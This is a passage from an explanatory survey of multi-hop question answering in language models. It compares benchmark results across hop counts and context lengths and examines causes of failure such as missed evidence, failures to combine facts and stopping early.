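The prediction is still too low if we apply the rule only to finding the evidence. On one-hop questions, accuracy with the long excerpt was 92 percent of accuracy with the needed paragraph alone. Four losses of that size would lower the four-hop score from 93.2 to about 66 percent. Trouble finding paragraphs is therefore more than enough to explain the fall, without assuming that the models also struggled to combine them.

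The longer questions are easier than this arithmetic implies, possibly because paragraphs that share a keyword are easier to find together than separately. Models may also be skipping hops, as they could on the question about the pedestal, or the one-hop questions may be about more obscure details. Gupta and colleagues scored only whole questions, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Asking each step separately, with the correct answers to earlier steps supplied, would help.

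### What else changes with the hop count

Correct answers average 4.6 words for one hop, 7.0 for two, 9.6 for three and 10.8 for four, and longer answers can by themselves lower scores. But answer length can't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because the models gave the same long answers when they had only the needed paragraphs, and scored almost as well with four hops as with one. Answer length could still matter when the text is also long, because a model then has to find each part of the answer separately.

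Some four-hop questions ask for a list and don't require the model to follow a chain. One says that the river swelled, the frogs fell silent, the lanterns sputtered and the compasses spun, then asks which four omens villagers took as signs of a flood. The correct answer is those same four events, so a model could copy it from the question. Another asks for four malfunctions in a telescope, and no malfunction is needed to find the next. A model that finds only three of them gets the question wrong, but not because it failed to follow a chain.

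OpenAI's GraphWalks, a test from 2025, also requires lists as answers. The model reads a long set of links between points with meaningless labels and has to name every point a given number of links away from a starting point. It has to follow the links in order, but each extra hop can also add many points to the answer, so a lower score at greater depth may come partly from having more items to list.

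The two list questions come from NovelHopQA's description of four kinds of mistake: leaving out the last hop, confusing two people, using only part of the evidence, and drifting to an irrelevant detail. Gupta and colleagues give one example of each but don't count how often they occur, so we can't tell which kind causes the fall in accuracy. The first and third kinds are also hard to tell apart, because in both examples the model names three items and omits the fourth.

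The filtering figures are also inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite alone missed about 91 of the 1,000 one-hop questions when given only the needed paragraphs. A filter that discards every question any model missed should have removed at least that many, but Gupta and colleagues removed only 37. At four hops, the same model missed about 104 and they removed 42. The final test must therefore include questions that at least one model couldn't answer even when given only the needed paragraphs. This probably has little effect on the trend, since the removals were similar at every hop count, but a wrong answer on the long excerpt doesn't always mean the model failed to find the evidence.

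The newest of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from March 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of how far accuracy falls in the best current models.

### One or two hops in a million characters

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested newer models on texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters (about 2,000 to more than 200,000 tokens). In one experiment, they hid a sentence such as "There was a vegan guest, named Stuart" in a single text assembled from books. The one-hop question asks which character can't eat fish-based meals. The two-hop question asks which character can't eat brandade, so answering it also requires knowing that brandade is made with fish.

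This comparison is cleaner than NovelHopQA's in one respect, because the text, the hidden sentence and the answer are the same for both questions. But the second fact comes from the model's own knowledge, not from the document. The table shows how many answers out of 16 were correct for each of the five models that could take in the full million characters, with the one-hop result first in each cell and the two-hop result second. The models had to answer without any explanation.

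| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 1 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16, 16 | 16, 16 | 16, 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16, 16 | 16, 16 | 14, 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16, 11 | 16, 13 | 16, 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16, 16 | 16, 9 | 16, 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16, 10 | 14, 8 | 8, 4 |
| All five, out of 80 | 80, 69 | 78, 62 | 70, 50 |

Across the five models, the gap between one hop and two grows from 14 points in the shortest text to 25 in the longest, but the models differ a lot. GPT-5 loses almost no accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash finds the sentence at all three lengths when the question mentions fish, but often misses it in longer texts when the question mentions brandade. Gemini 3 Flash gets five two-hop questions wrong even in the shortest text, so length can't have caused those mistakes. With only 16 questions per cell, a difference of one or two answers means little.

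The gap also depends on whether the prompt asks for reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for the answer and the line numbers of the evidence. When they added a request for a few sentences of reasoning, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points on two-hop questions but only 2.2 points on one-hop questions.

In a second experiment, both facts were in the text. In a typical pair, one fact is that a company called Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and the other is that the company is based in Mumbai. The question asks which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98 percent at lengths up to a million characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93 and 100 percent up to 700,000. These results show that a second hop within the document need not be difficult for recent models, even in a very long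 text. However, the filler consisted of unrelated facts chosen so that models wouldn't confuse them with the needed ones, so a model could probably answer by finding the only smart wearable in the text and ignoring Mumbai.

The "retrieval" in the title refers to systems that search for passages and then give them to a model. Banerjee and colleagues measured how many lines such a search has to return from a million characters of text to include all the evidence for every question. It needed 96 of about 5,700 lines for the one-hop questions and 890 for the two-hop ones. A second program that re-sorted the results helped considerably, and in one of the three assembled books it cut the number to 1 line for one hop and 149 for two. No language model answered questions in these measurements, so they show that an extra hop can make evidence harder to find, before a model has to combine any of it.

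The same difficulty appeared in a test that used 609 news articles rather than a single document. When the search retrieved ten passages, they included at least one of the needed facts for 82 percent of questions, but all of the needed facts for only 19 percent.

### Agents working through a folder

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, six leading models from 2026, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, worked as agents with tools for searching and reading files. They answered 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, so this is a test with many documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the question, and in the other it held the whole collection. Each model answered each question three times. These are the averages for the six models, in percent:

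| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8 | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Needed documents only | 100 | 92.5 | 84.5 | 66.3 |
| Whole folder | 97.2 | 79.6 | 70.5 | 57.1 |

As in NovelHopQA, extra material lowered accuracy more when there were more hops, by about 3 points on two-hop questions and by 9 to 14 points on longer ones. Unlike in NovelHopQA, accuracy also fell steeply without the extra material, by 34 points from two hops to five.

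The difference may lie in what the models had to do with the evidence. They received whole documents instead of single paragraphs, and some questions required more than looking up facts. One asks for the total exposure to a company across several investments, excluding those already sold. Others require working out which version of a set of rules was in force on a particular date. If these figures are right, something besides finding the evidence also gets harder as chains lengthen.

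These figures call for caution, though. There are only seven five-hop questions, so a single question that every model always fails lowers their average by 14 points. The hop counts are also doubtful. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* outlines the chain behind each question, and its outlines for the seven five-hop questions have only two to four stages. The outlines are unverified too, so it remains unclear how many steps each question needs.

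The scoring program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format. For example, it treated "$8.4M" and "$8.4 million" as different answers. A more tolerant program changed 46 verdicts on 10 questions from wrong to right, and a human review found two other questions defective. The slope could change noticeably if most of the affected questions have four or five hops.

### More hops and more distractors

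CRiT-QA, the version of MuSiQue with invented answers and false chains, also takes its paragraphs from several Wikipedia articles rather than a single document. Yun and colleagues tested ten models on it. On average, the models gave exactly the right answer to 31.9 percent of two-hop questions, 27.8 percent of three-hop questions and 22.0 percent of four-hop questions.

Part of this fall comes from the test's design, because each extra hop also adds a false chain. Every false step has its own paragraph, so if the false chains never rejoin the correct one, a two-hop question has three misleading paragraphs and a four-hop question has ten. The number of needed paragraphs only doubles, from two to four. Yun and colleagues intended difficulty to rise in this way, but they don't report accuracy by hop for the version without false chains, so their results don't show how much of the fall comes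 from chain length alone.

The fall is also uneven. GPT-4o's F1 dropped from 52.8 with two hops to 36.5 with four, and Llama-3-8B's dropped from 28.9 to 10.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right answer 44.9 percent of the time with two hops, 45.1 percent with three, and 40.7 percent with four. That small drop is uncertain because Yun and colleagues give two overall scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full test, 44.3 and 47.7 percent, and the hop-by-hop figures fit the lower one.

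### Nearly flat accuracy in chemistry

Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller decline. They took short extracts from the introductions of chemistry papers, had a model pick out substances and the relations between them, and linked these into chains of one to four hops. Each hop had to come from a different source text, so this is another test with many documents. It has 971 questions, about 245 for each hop count.

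When given the relevant texts, models that reason before answering were slightly less accurate on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions, but their accuracy then stayed roughly level up to four hops. They wrote more reasoning as the number of hops rose, which may be how they kept their accuracy up. Models that answer directly also did better with one hop than with several. Overall accuracy for the 13 models ranged from 63 to 84 percent, so the questions weren't too easy to show a decline.

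This result resembles the first row of the NovelHopQA table. In both tests the model received a short text containing the evidence and little else. The prompts in the chemistry test were at most about 2,000 tokens long, so the model had little to search through.

The way the test was made may partly explain why accuracy stays fairly flat as chains get longer. Khodadad and colleagues discarded every question that all 13 models got wrong. If the discarded questions tended to have three or four hops, removing them would have raised the scores on longer chains the most. Some questions also contain more clues than necessary. One describes a substance both as made from carbon dioxide and as the simplest carboxylic acid, then asks which process uses it. The second description is enough to identify formic acid, so a model that knows some chemistry can ignore the text about carbon dioxide.

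### Comparing the falls

The tests use different questions, models and scoring rules, so their accuracy levels aren't comparable. The fall in accuracy with each added hop gives a rough idea of how much the conditions matter.

| Test | Documents | Text supplied | Hops compared | Points lost per added hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelHopQA | One | Needed paragraphs | 1 to 4 | 0.3 |
| NovelHopQA | One | 64,000-token excerpt | 1 to 4 | 4.2 |
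| Banerjee and colleagues | One | 10,000 characters | 1 to 2 | 14 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One | 1 million characters | 1 to 2 | 25 |
| CRiT-QA | Many | Needed paragraphs and false chains | 2 to 4 | 5.0 |
| *Clean Scores* | Many | Needed documents | 2 to 5 | 11 |
| *Clean Scores* | Many | Whole folder | 2 to 5 | 13 |
| Khodadad and colleagues | Many | Needed texts | 1 to 4 | Small after the first hop |

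Whether a test uses one document or many seems to matter less than the text around the evidence. In all three tests that gave models the same questions with more or less surrounding text, extra hops reduced accuracy more when there was more surrounding text. Length isn't the only factor, since Tao and colleagues' rebuilt MuSiQue questions were harder than the originals even though their texts were short. Those texts were full of competing paths. A model has to pick out the right evidence whether it is surrounded by a large amount of text or by a few similar paragraphs.

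None of these tests isolates the effect of chain length. To isolate it, a tester would have to change only the number of facts the question requires from the document, keeping the text, the number of distractors and the length of the answer the same. The bridge passage allows this on a small scale. "In what year did keepers first light the lighthouse in Pavel Orsk's birthplace?" takes two hops and the full question takes four, but both are asked about the same eight sentences, with the same rival year and the same answer.

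## Why do models fail at later hops?

Models can fail at later hops for at least five reasons. A model may carry an earlier mistake forward, or the last question may be harder than the others. The model may fail to find the evidence, or find all of it but fail to connect it. It may also stop before the end of the chain or wander away from it. A score doesn't distinguish these causes, but a tester can often tell them apart by changing one thing and checking whether the answer improves.

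| Cause | How it could look on the bridge question | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier error carried forward | The model names Quill instead of Orsk, then correctly follows Quill to 1894 | The later steps come out right when the tester supplies the correct earlier answers |
| Last question harder in itself | The passage gives the lighthouse's age instead of a year, so the model has to subtract | The model still fails when asked only the last question, with the right names and only the needed sentence |
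| Evidence not found | The model overlooks the lighthouse sentence in a long text | The answer comes out right when the tester points to the sentence or removes the other text |
| Evidence found but not connected | The model finds all four sentences but still answers 1894 | The model answers each single question correctly from the same text, but not the nested one |
| Stopping early or wandering | The model answers "Lethe Harbour", or reaches 1871 and goes on to the Vell Bridge | The wrong answer is an intermediate answer, or the written reasoning contains extra steps |

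These tests overlap. Supplying the earlier answers also shows the model which steps to take, and pointing to a sentence leaves less text to search. A model can also fail a question for two reasons at once. If it overlooks the lighthouse sentence and is bad at subtraction, pointing to the sentence won't produce the right year, even though overlooking that sentence was part of the problem.

### A mistake carried forward or a harder last step

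Omanic, the test by Gu and colleagues, compares the first two causes directly. It is closed-book, so the results don't show how well models find evidence in a text. It has 967 four-step questions, which ten students checked and corrected over about 300 hours. Each step is also a separate question with four answer options.

One question asks which political party was founded in the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*, a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-person committees can be formed from a group of seven. The answers to the four steps are George Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. The committee step doesn't need an earlier answer, so the steps aren't a pure chain. In the description published with the data, Gu and colleagues list three shapes of question, and in some of them one step needs two earlier answers. In all three, the fourth step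 depends directly or indirectly on every other step.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each step, with the models either answering directly or writing out their reasoning first.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, direct | 93.3 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 95.8 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
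| GPT-4o, direct | 89.8 | 66.4 | 72.1 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 92.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 | 75.5 |

GPT-5.4's accuracy hardly changes over the first three steps and then drops by 19 points. If errors built up along the chain, we would expect a more gradual decline.

When models worked from their own earlier answers, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0 percent of the time on average. When they were given the correct earlier answers, they still got it wrong 28.3 percent of the time. Mistakes carried forward from earlier steps therefore add only 4.7 percentage points, and about 86 percent of the fourth-step error rate remains when those mistakes are removed.

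Gu and colleagues conclude that multi-hop inference is "intrinsically more fragile in later hops", but their results don't support this. They acknowledge that the fourth step is harder even when the earlier answers are correct. With those answers filled in, the last question in their example is "In Ireland, which political party was founded 35 years before 1968?" This is a single question, and a model would find it just as hard if it came first. Answering it takes a subtraction and then a fact about 1933, whereas the first step only requires knowing who wrote a famous play. To show that position matters, a tester would have to put equally hard questions at different positions.

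The last step may be harder because of how the questions were made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added steps to MuSiQue questions, using a database of facts. Every question had to include at least one step with a calculation. Some of these steps contain several operations, which may be why written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the second step alone from 66 to 94 percent.

The 4.7 points probably understate how much a carried-forward error would lower accuracy in a test on a document. By the product rule, GPT-5.4 would make at least one mistake in the first three steps of about 37 percent of chains. If that rate is typical, models still got the fourth step right in nearly 60 percent of the chains with an earlier mistake. The answer options make recovery easier. A model that wrongly takes Shaw's country to be the United Kingdom can still pick Fine Gael, because it is the only one of the four parties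 listed that was founded in 1933. In the bridge passage, by contrast, a model that follows Quill reaches a complete but wrong answer.

### Whether the filter selected hard last steps

Gu and colleagues also filtered their questions for difficulty. They gave each one to four small models and discarded it if two or more answered correctly. The whole question has the same options and answer as its last step, so a small model could answer correctly by recognizing the right option, without working through the earlier steps. The filter would therefore remove questions with easy last steps, leaving those with hard ones.

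The filter can't account for the whole drop, though. It discarded 3,415 questions and left 10,296 for training, so it removed about a quarter. If it removed the same share of the test questions, and GPT-5.4 could have answered the last step of all the removed ones, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the fourth step would have been about 75 percent before filtering. That is still 10 points below its accuracy on the third.

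The real effect may be much smaller. If four models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right 26 percent of the time, which is close to the share of questions the filter removed. If the filter used the multiple-choice format, it may have discarded questions almost at random.

It is also unclear whether the 967 test questions went through the filter, because Gu and colleagues describe it only for the training set. Qwen3-8B, one of the four filter models, scored 25.7 percent on the test questions when answering directly, about the same as guessing, and 56.4 percent with written reasoning. The low direct score could mean that the questions were filtered, or only that they were too hard for the model to answer without reasoning.

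### Missing facts and failures to connect

Omanic's evidence that models fail to connect facts comes from the whole questions, not the fourth step. Gu and colleagues grouped the whole questions by how many steps a model had answered wrongly. Models that answered directly got only about 60 percent of the whole questions right even when they had answered every step correctly, a compositionality gap of about 40 percent. The true gap may be larger, because a model that can't combine the steps still has a one-in-four chance of guessing the answer. Allowing for guessing, models may have combined the steps on fewer than half of these questions.

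Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points when a model knew all four steps. The gain shrank as the model got more steps wrong, and with three wrong, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Gu and colleagues call this a "knowledge floor", meaning that reasoning helps a model use the facts it has but doesn't supply missing ones. Questions with three wrong steps are probably harder in other ways, so missing facts may not be the only reason the gain shrank.

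Written reasoning can help testers tell whether a model failed to connect the facts or lacked one of them. If the model knows the fact needed at each step, but answers the whole question correctly only when it writes out its reasoning, it had trouble connecting the facts. If writing out the reasoning doesn't help, a missing fact is more likely. In a test on a document, the tester can also supply that fact and ask again.

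### Evidence that a search misses

In systems that search a collection before answering, later hops are at a disadvantage because a search can't look for Orsk's birthplace until the system has identified Orsk. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* analyzed 6,401 hops from MuSiQue and found that the search failed to return the right paragraph for 30.7 percent of them, more often at later hops. The rate at which the system had the right paragraph but missed the needed fact stayed around 9 percent at every position, so the decline at later hops came from the search. However, the analysis also describes the two kinds of failure as almost equally common, which is hard to reconcile with these rates.

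A system can retrieve all the evidence it needs and still answer wrongly. *PRISM* (2025) describes a search system built from several language-model agents and examines 181 MuSiQue questions on which the system's answer didn't exactly match the gold answer. The system had retrieved all the needed paragraphs for about 53 percent of these questions, compared with about 37 percent of the mismatches on HotpotQA. Some of the mismatched answers may have been correct but worded differently. Three-hop and four-hop questions made up 67 percent of the questions with incomplete evidence and 59 percent of those with mismatched answers, which suggests that additional hops hurt retrieval more than answering.

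The main cause also differs between models. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, GPT-5 tended to miss evidence, while Mistral's model was good at finding the right documents but often failed to use them when other material was present. Better search would therefore help GPT-5 more than Mistral's model.

### Evidence overlooked in the middle

A model that receives the whole text can still overlook part of it. Nelson Liu and colleagues named this problem "lost in the middle" after finding that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of the text. Each of their questions needed only one document. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, extended the work to questions of two to four hops, with the needed documents placed among 20. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, all now long out of date. Accuracy depended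 on where the needed documents were, and it was generally higher when they were next to each other. Having the models write out their reasoning raised overall accuracy for two of them but didn't remove the effect of position.

Documents that are far apart also occupy different positions, so it is hard to say whether distance or position matters. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate the two. They gave models 18 documents, two of which were needed to answer the question, and divided the 18 positions into a beginning, a middle and an end of six each. One experiment put both needed documents in the same third, at varying distances from each other, and another put them in different thirds. The main tests used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, and 402 questions from NeoQA, a dataset about fictional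 news events.

On MuSiQue, the distance between the two documents usually made little difference when both were in the same third of the context, but moving both to another third could change accuracy a lot. Ministral-8B gave exactly the right answer to 29.7 percent of questions when both documents were at the beginning, 18.7 percent when both were in the middle, and about 15 percent when both were at the end.

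### How weak is the weakest link?

Zhang and colleagues say that accuracy collapses to the level of the least visible document, which they call the "weakest link effect". With one document at the beginning and one in the middle, Ministral-8B scored 21.5 percent, below the average of its scores for those two positions (24.2 percent) but well above its score for the middle alone (18.7 percent).

A simpler explanation is that the model has to notice both documents, and each is easier to notice in some places than in others. If it notices them independently, the score for a mixed pair should be the geometric mean of the two scores:

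√(29.7 × 18.7) = 23.6 percent

The actual score is about 2 points lower. For Qwen2.5-14B, the same calculation gives 31.7 percent, compared with an actual score of 30.1 and a score of 28.2 for the middle alone. Both models' results fall between the predictions of independent noticing and a strict weakest link. Under either account, accuracy drops when just one fact in a chain is in a bad position, and a longer chain is more likely to have such a fact.

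Distance or exact position can also matter more than the main experiment suggests. On one group of questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 36.6 to 25.0 percent when the second needed document moved from second place to sixth. The first needed document stayed in first place, and both were still in the first third.

### Recognizing evidence and combining it

Zhang and colleagues also tried to distinguish failures to recognize evidence from failures to combine it. They added an instruction that began "The answer is in Document X and Document Y", with the correct numbers filled in. This should help a model that can combine two facts but has overlooked one of them, and make little difference to a model that can't combine them.

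On MuSiQue, the instruction helped every model at every position, and generally helped most where the models had done worst. The gains were 1.7 to 7.3 points at the beginning, 5.3 to 12.1 in the middle and 4.8 to 11.5 at the end. These are upper estimates of the points lost to poor recognition, because the instruction also reduces the number of documents to consider from 18 to two, which may make combining them easier.

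The researchers also gave the models only the two needed documents. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on two-hop MuSiQue questions.

| What the model received | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 documents, needed ones in the middle | 18.7 | 28.2 |
| The same, with the instruction | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| Only the two needed documents | 37.4 | 41.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the drops in accuracy come largely from recognition. That plausibly explains the differences between positions, but not all the failures. Qwen2.5-14B still missed 58 percent of questions when there was nothing to search through. Strict scoring accounts for some of these misses, since more lenient rules would raise MuSiQue scores by roughly 8 to 15 points. Most would remain, and the models may have failed to combine the facts or misread the question.

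When the models were given only the needed documents, accuracy also didn't fall steadily as the number of hops increased. The five models averaged 36 percent on two-hop questions, 30 percent on three-hop and 35 percent on four-hop. As with NovelHopQA, extra hops lowered accuracy much less when the models didn't have to find the evidence. The questions at each hop count are different, though, and some of those with more hops may be easier to answer by a shortcut.

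An instruction that pointed to the wrong documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but had little effect on NeoQA. One possible explanation is that many NeoQA questions compare facts that a model can find in any order, while in MuSiQue it usually has to find one fact before it can look for the next. Another is that NeoQA gives the model answer options, which may help it find the evidence despite the instruction.

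Misleading instructions affected Qwen3-8B less when it reasoned before answering, but reasoning made its output about six times as long on NeoQA. Reasoning didn't completely solve the recognition problem, since pointing to the right documents still raised the model's MuSiQue scores by 2.6 to 5.3 points.

### A possible limit on what one answer can carry

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound ...*, propose a more general reason for failure at later hops. They argue that a model can put only so much information into one continuous response, including any written reasoning, and that accuracy must fall once a question demands more.

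They measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. Their argument has two parts. A result called Fano's inequality says that a model can't be reliably right unless its output removes most of the uncertainty about the answer. Information theory also says that an output can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the output is. Together these give

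h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log₂(N − 1) ≥ D − K

where Acc is accuracy, N is the number of possible answers, D is the information the question demands and K is the capacity of the output. The term h(Acc) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and is never more than one bit. If all the possible answers are equally likely, a looser but simpler limit follows:

Acc ≤ (K + 1) ÷ D

For example, choosing among 1,024 equally likely answers requires 10 bits. With a capacity K of 4 bits, accuracy can be at most 50 percent. Wan and colleagues call the point where demand overtakes capacity an "accuracy cliff", but in the formula the limit falls gradually. If demand exceeds K + 1 by 10 percent, the limit is still 91 percent.

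The sharp drop comes from a further assumption about how demand grows with the number of hops h and the length of the text L:

D = D₀ + α × L × γ^(h − 1)

Fitting this formula to the scores of Qwen3-14B with written reasoning gave a γ of about 2.08 and a D₀ of zero. Each extra hop therefore roughly doubles the demand, so a four-hop question on a 1,000-token text is about as demanding as a one-hop question on a 9,000-token text.

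They tested the idea on 7,200 invented questions of one to four hops, in texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens. The evidence was out of order and surrounded by similar statements. They also built a system, InfoQA, that makes a separate call to the model for each step and rewrites the question with each new answer. These are F1 scores for Qwen3-14B:

| Hops | Direct, 500 tokens | Direct, 10,000 tokens | With reasoning, 500 tokens | With reasoning, 10,000 tokens | InfoQA, 10,000 tokens |
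|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 91 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Two | 78 | 18 | 100 | 76 | 89 |
| Three | 70 | 4 | 97 | 27 | 42 |
| Four | 26 | 0 | 98 | 9 | 30 |

With written reasoning, four-hop questions were almost as easy as one-hop questions in the shortest texts but nearly impossible in the longest. If every hop were as easy as the one-hop question, the product rule would predict a four-hop score of about 85 at 10,000 tokens (0.96^4), but the model scored 9. In NovelHopQA, four-hop accuracy was higher than the product rule predicted, so the relation between hops and length depends heavily on the test.

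One likely reason is the number of misleading statements, or distractors, in the text. Wan and colleagues added more distractors with each hop, so a four-hop text had 2.8 times as many as a one-hop text of the same length. The evidence therefore became harder to find as the hop count rose. They also write in an appendix that removing the distractors almost eliminated the effect of extra hops, which would suggest that models struggle to find the facts rather than to combine them. But elsewhere in the paper, they give the same scores for InfoQA without its step-by-step decomposition. This version scored only 28 on one-hop questions at 10,000 tokens, which would be strange for a text with no distractors.

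### What the capacity limit assumes

The mathematics is sound, but it isn't clear that it applies to questions about a document. Given the bridge passage and the question, only 1871 is possible. The remaining uncertainty, as the theorem defines it, is therefore zero, so the demand is zero and the limit rules nothing out. Wan and colleagues instead treat all the plausible candidates in the text as equally likely. This may reasonably describe a reader who hasn't yet worked out the answer, but then the difficulty lies in working it out, which the theorem doesn't measure.

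Even if we accept their reading, a short answer can carry plenty of information. The bridge passage has two candidate years, so one bit is enough to choose between them. The models in the experiment could write up to 4,096 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 17 bits. The theoretical maximum is therefore tens of thousands of bits, while the fitted capacity with written reasoning was 131 bits.

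That figure comes from fitting four parameters to 24 average scores, separately for each way of prompting the model. The fit is fairly close, but the estimated demand for the same questions changes with the prompt, although demand is supposed to be a property of the question. Some scores also exceed the fitted limit. For example, the model with written reasoning scored 49 on four-hop questions in 4,000-token texts, where the limit is 37. The curve usefully summarizes how hops and length interacted in this test, but these scores don't show that a limit on output caused the decline.

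InfoQA's results give more practical support to splitting up a question. Over all questions of two to four hops, it averaged 86, compared with 73 for ordinary written reasoning. Separate calls could help by reducing the amount of information in each response, as the theory predicts, but each call also specifies which fact to find next and removes old reasoning. InfoQA still scored only 30 on four-hop questions in the longest texts. Wan and colleagues trace many of its remaining errors to an earlier step, where a rewritten question lost a detail, such as a date, and so led to a plausible wrong path.

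### Stopping early and wandering

The written reasoning of a model can show whether it took too few steps or too many. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav and colleagues collected 1,440 answers from six models to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They removed questions whose answers were missing from the text and sorted the remaining 1,080 answers by hand into seven categories:

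| Number of hops | Category |
|---|---|
| As many as needed | All correct |
| As many as needed | Some wrong |
| Too few | All correct, but incomplete |
| Too few | Incomplete and some wrong |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops after the needed ones |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops before or between the needed ones |
| Any | The model misunderstood the question |

In one study, a hop is a move to a new document, so testers using a single document would have to count facts instead. The researchers also marked each answer for coverage (whether the model used every needed document) and for overthinking, which means adding unnecessary details or checking the same thing more than twice. A model can therefore overthink without taking extra hops.

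Superfluous hops, which are irrelevant hops before or between the needed ones, were the most persistent error. They were especially common on four-hop questions, where they appeared in 73 percent of answers from the smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, and 45 percent of answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave exactly the right hops in 53 percent of its answers to two-hop questions, but in 9 percent of its answers to four-hop ones. The four-hop percentages match 8, 5 and 1 answers out of 11, so there may have been very few four-hop questions.

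Overthinking was also more common on the harder set, MuSiQue, where it appeared in 37 to 62 percent of answers, compared with 12 to 41 percent for HotpotQA. Answers with irrelevant hops early in the reasoning were wrong more often than those with irrelevant hops at the end. This makes sense because a model that has already found the right answer can add a useless step without changing it.

Yadav and colleagues call overthinking a cause of failure, but it may also result from missing evidence. A model that can't find where Orsk was born will probably keep looking, adding hops about other people and towns. Deviating from the expected steps also doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, since DeepSeek-R1 got many MuSiQue questions right even though its hops often didn't match the official ones.

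To test whether the extra hops are a cause of failure or a symptom, a tester could point the model to the missing evidence and count its hops again. If the extra hops disappear, the model had been searching for that evidence. If it still goes on to the Vell Bridge after finding 1871, the problem is that it fails to stop in time, and the tester could check whether cutting off the reasoning at 1871 gives more correct answers.

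## Can models connect the facts without writing down the steps?

Recent models can connect two or three facts without writing down the steps, and the strongest models of late 2026 can sometimes connect four or five. They do this far more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when they have to recall them from training.

The same question tests different abilities depending on whether the model may write out its steps. With a chain of thought, the bridge question becomes four short look-ups. Once the model has written that Ilse Tarn designed the Corran Bridge, it only has to match her name to the sentence about her training. If it has to give the year immediately, it must identify and use Tarn, Orsk and Lethe Harbour without writing them down. A score with written steps reflects how well the model plans a chain and carries out each look-up, while a score without them reflects how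 much of the chain the network can work through before the first word of its answer. The two scores can differ widely, as Wan and colleagues found with four-hop questions on short texts.

### Following a chain through the layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in many small models and 80 in some large ones. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. One part of each layer, called attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the top layer, the hidden state at the last token determines how the answer begins.

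As a model computes each word, results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. Writing a word gets around this because the word goes back in at the bottom layer, so every layer can use it.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer network to follow two-hop chains in its prompt and worked out what each layer did. Their chains were bare pairs of symbols, but the same method would work on the facts in the bridge passage, for example to answer "Under whom did the designer of the Corran Bridge train?"

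1. The first layer links the two names in each fact. The hidden state for Tarn now also contains "Corran Bridge", and the one for Orsk also contains "Tarn".
2. In the second layer, the end of the question looks for the name linked to the Corran Bridge, finds Tarn and copies it.
3. In the third layer, the end of the question looks for the name linked to Tarn and finds Orsk, which is the answer.

The model has to find Tarn by the end of the second layer. If it found Tarn only in the third, no layer would remain to find Orsk, and the model would fail even though both sentences were in the prompt.

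Each further hop takes another layer, so the full four-hop question would need five. In theory a network could use fewer, because it can join neighbouring facts in pairs in parallel, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. The network that Guo and colleagues trained learned the slower, one-layer-per-hop method. Large models have many more than five layers, but they also have to handle grammar, paraphrase and names that span several tokens.

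### Guessing between the ends of chains

Each of the small network's prompts contained five chains in shuffled order. Early in training, the network learned only to recognize which symbols ended a chain, and it picked one of them at random. In the bridge passage, recognizing an end would mean distinguishing Tarn, which appears both as an answer and as the start of another fact, from the last name in a chain, which appears only as an answer. After about 800 training steps, the network began to follow the chain, and its accuracy rose abruptly to 100 percent.

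Picking an end at random always works when the text contains only one chain, so a test of immediate answers needs distractor chains too.

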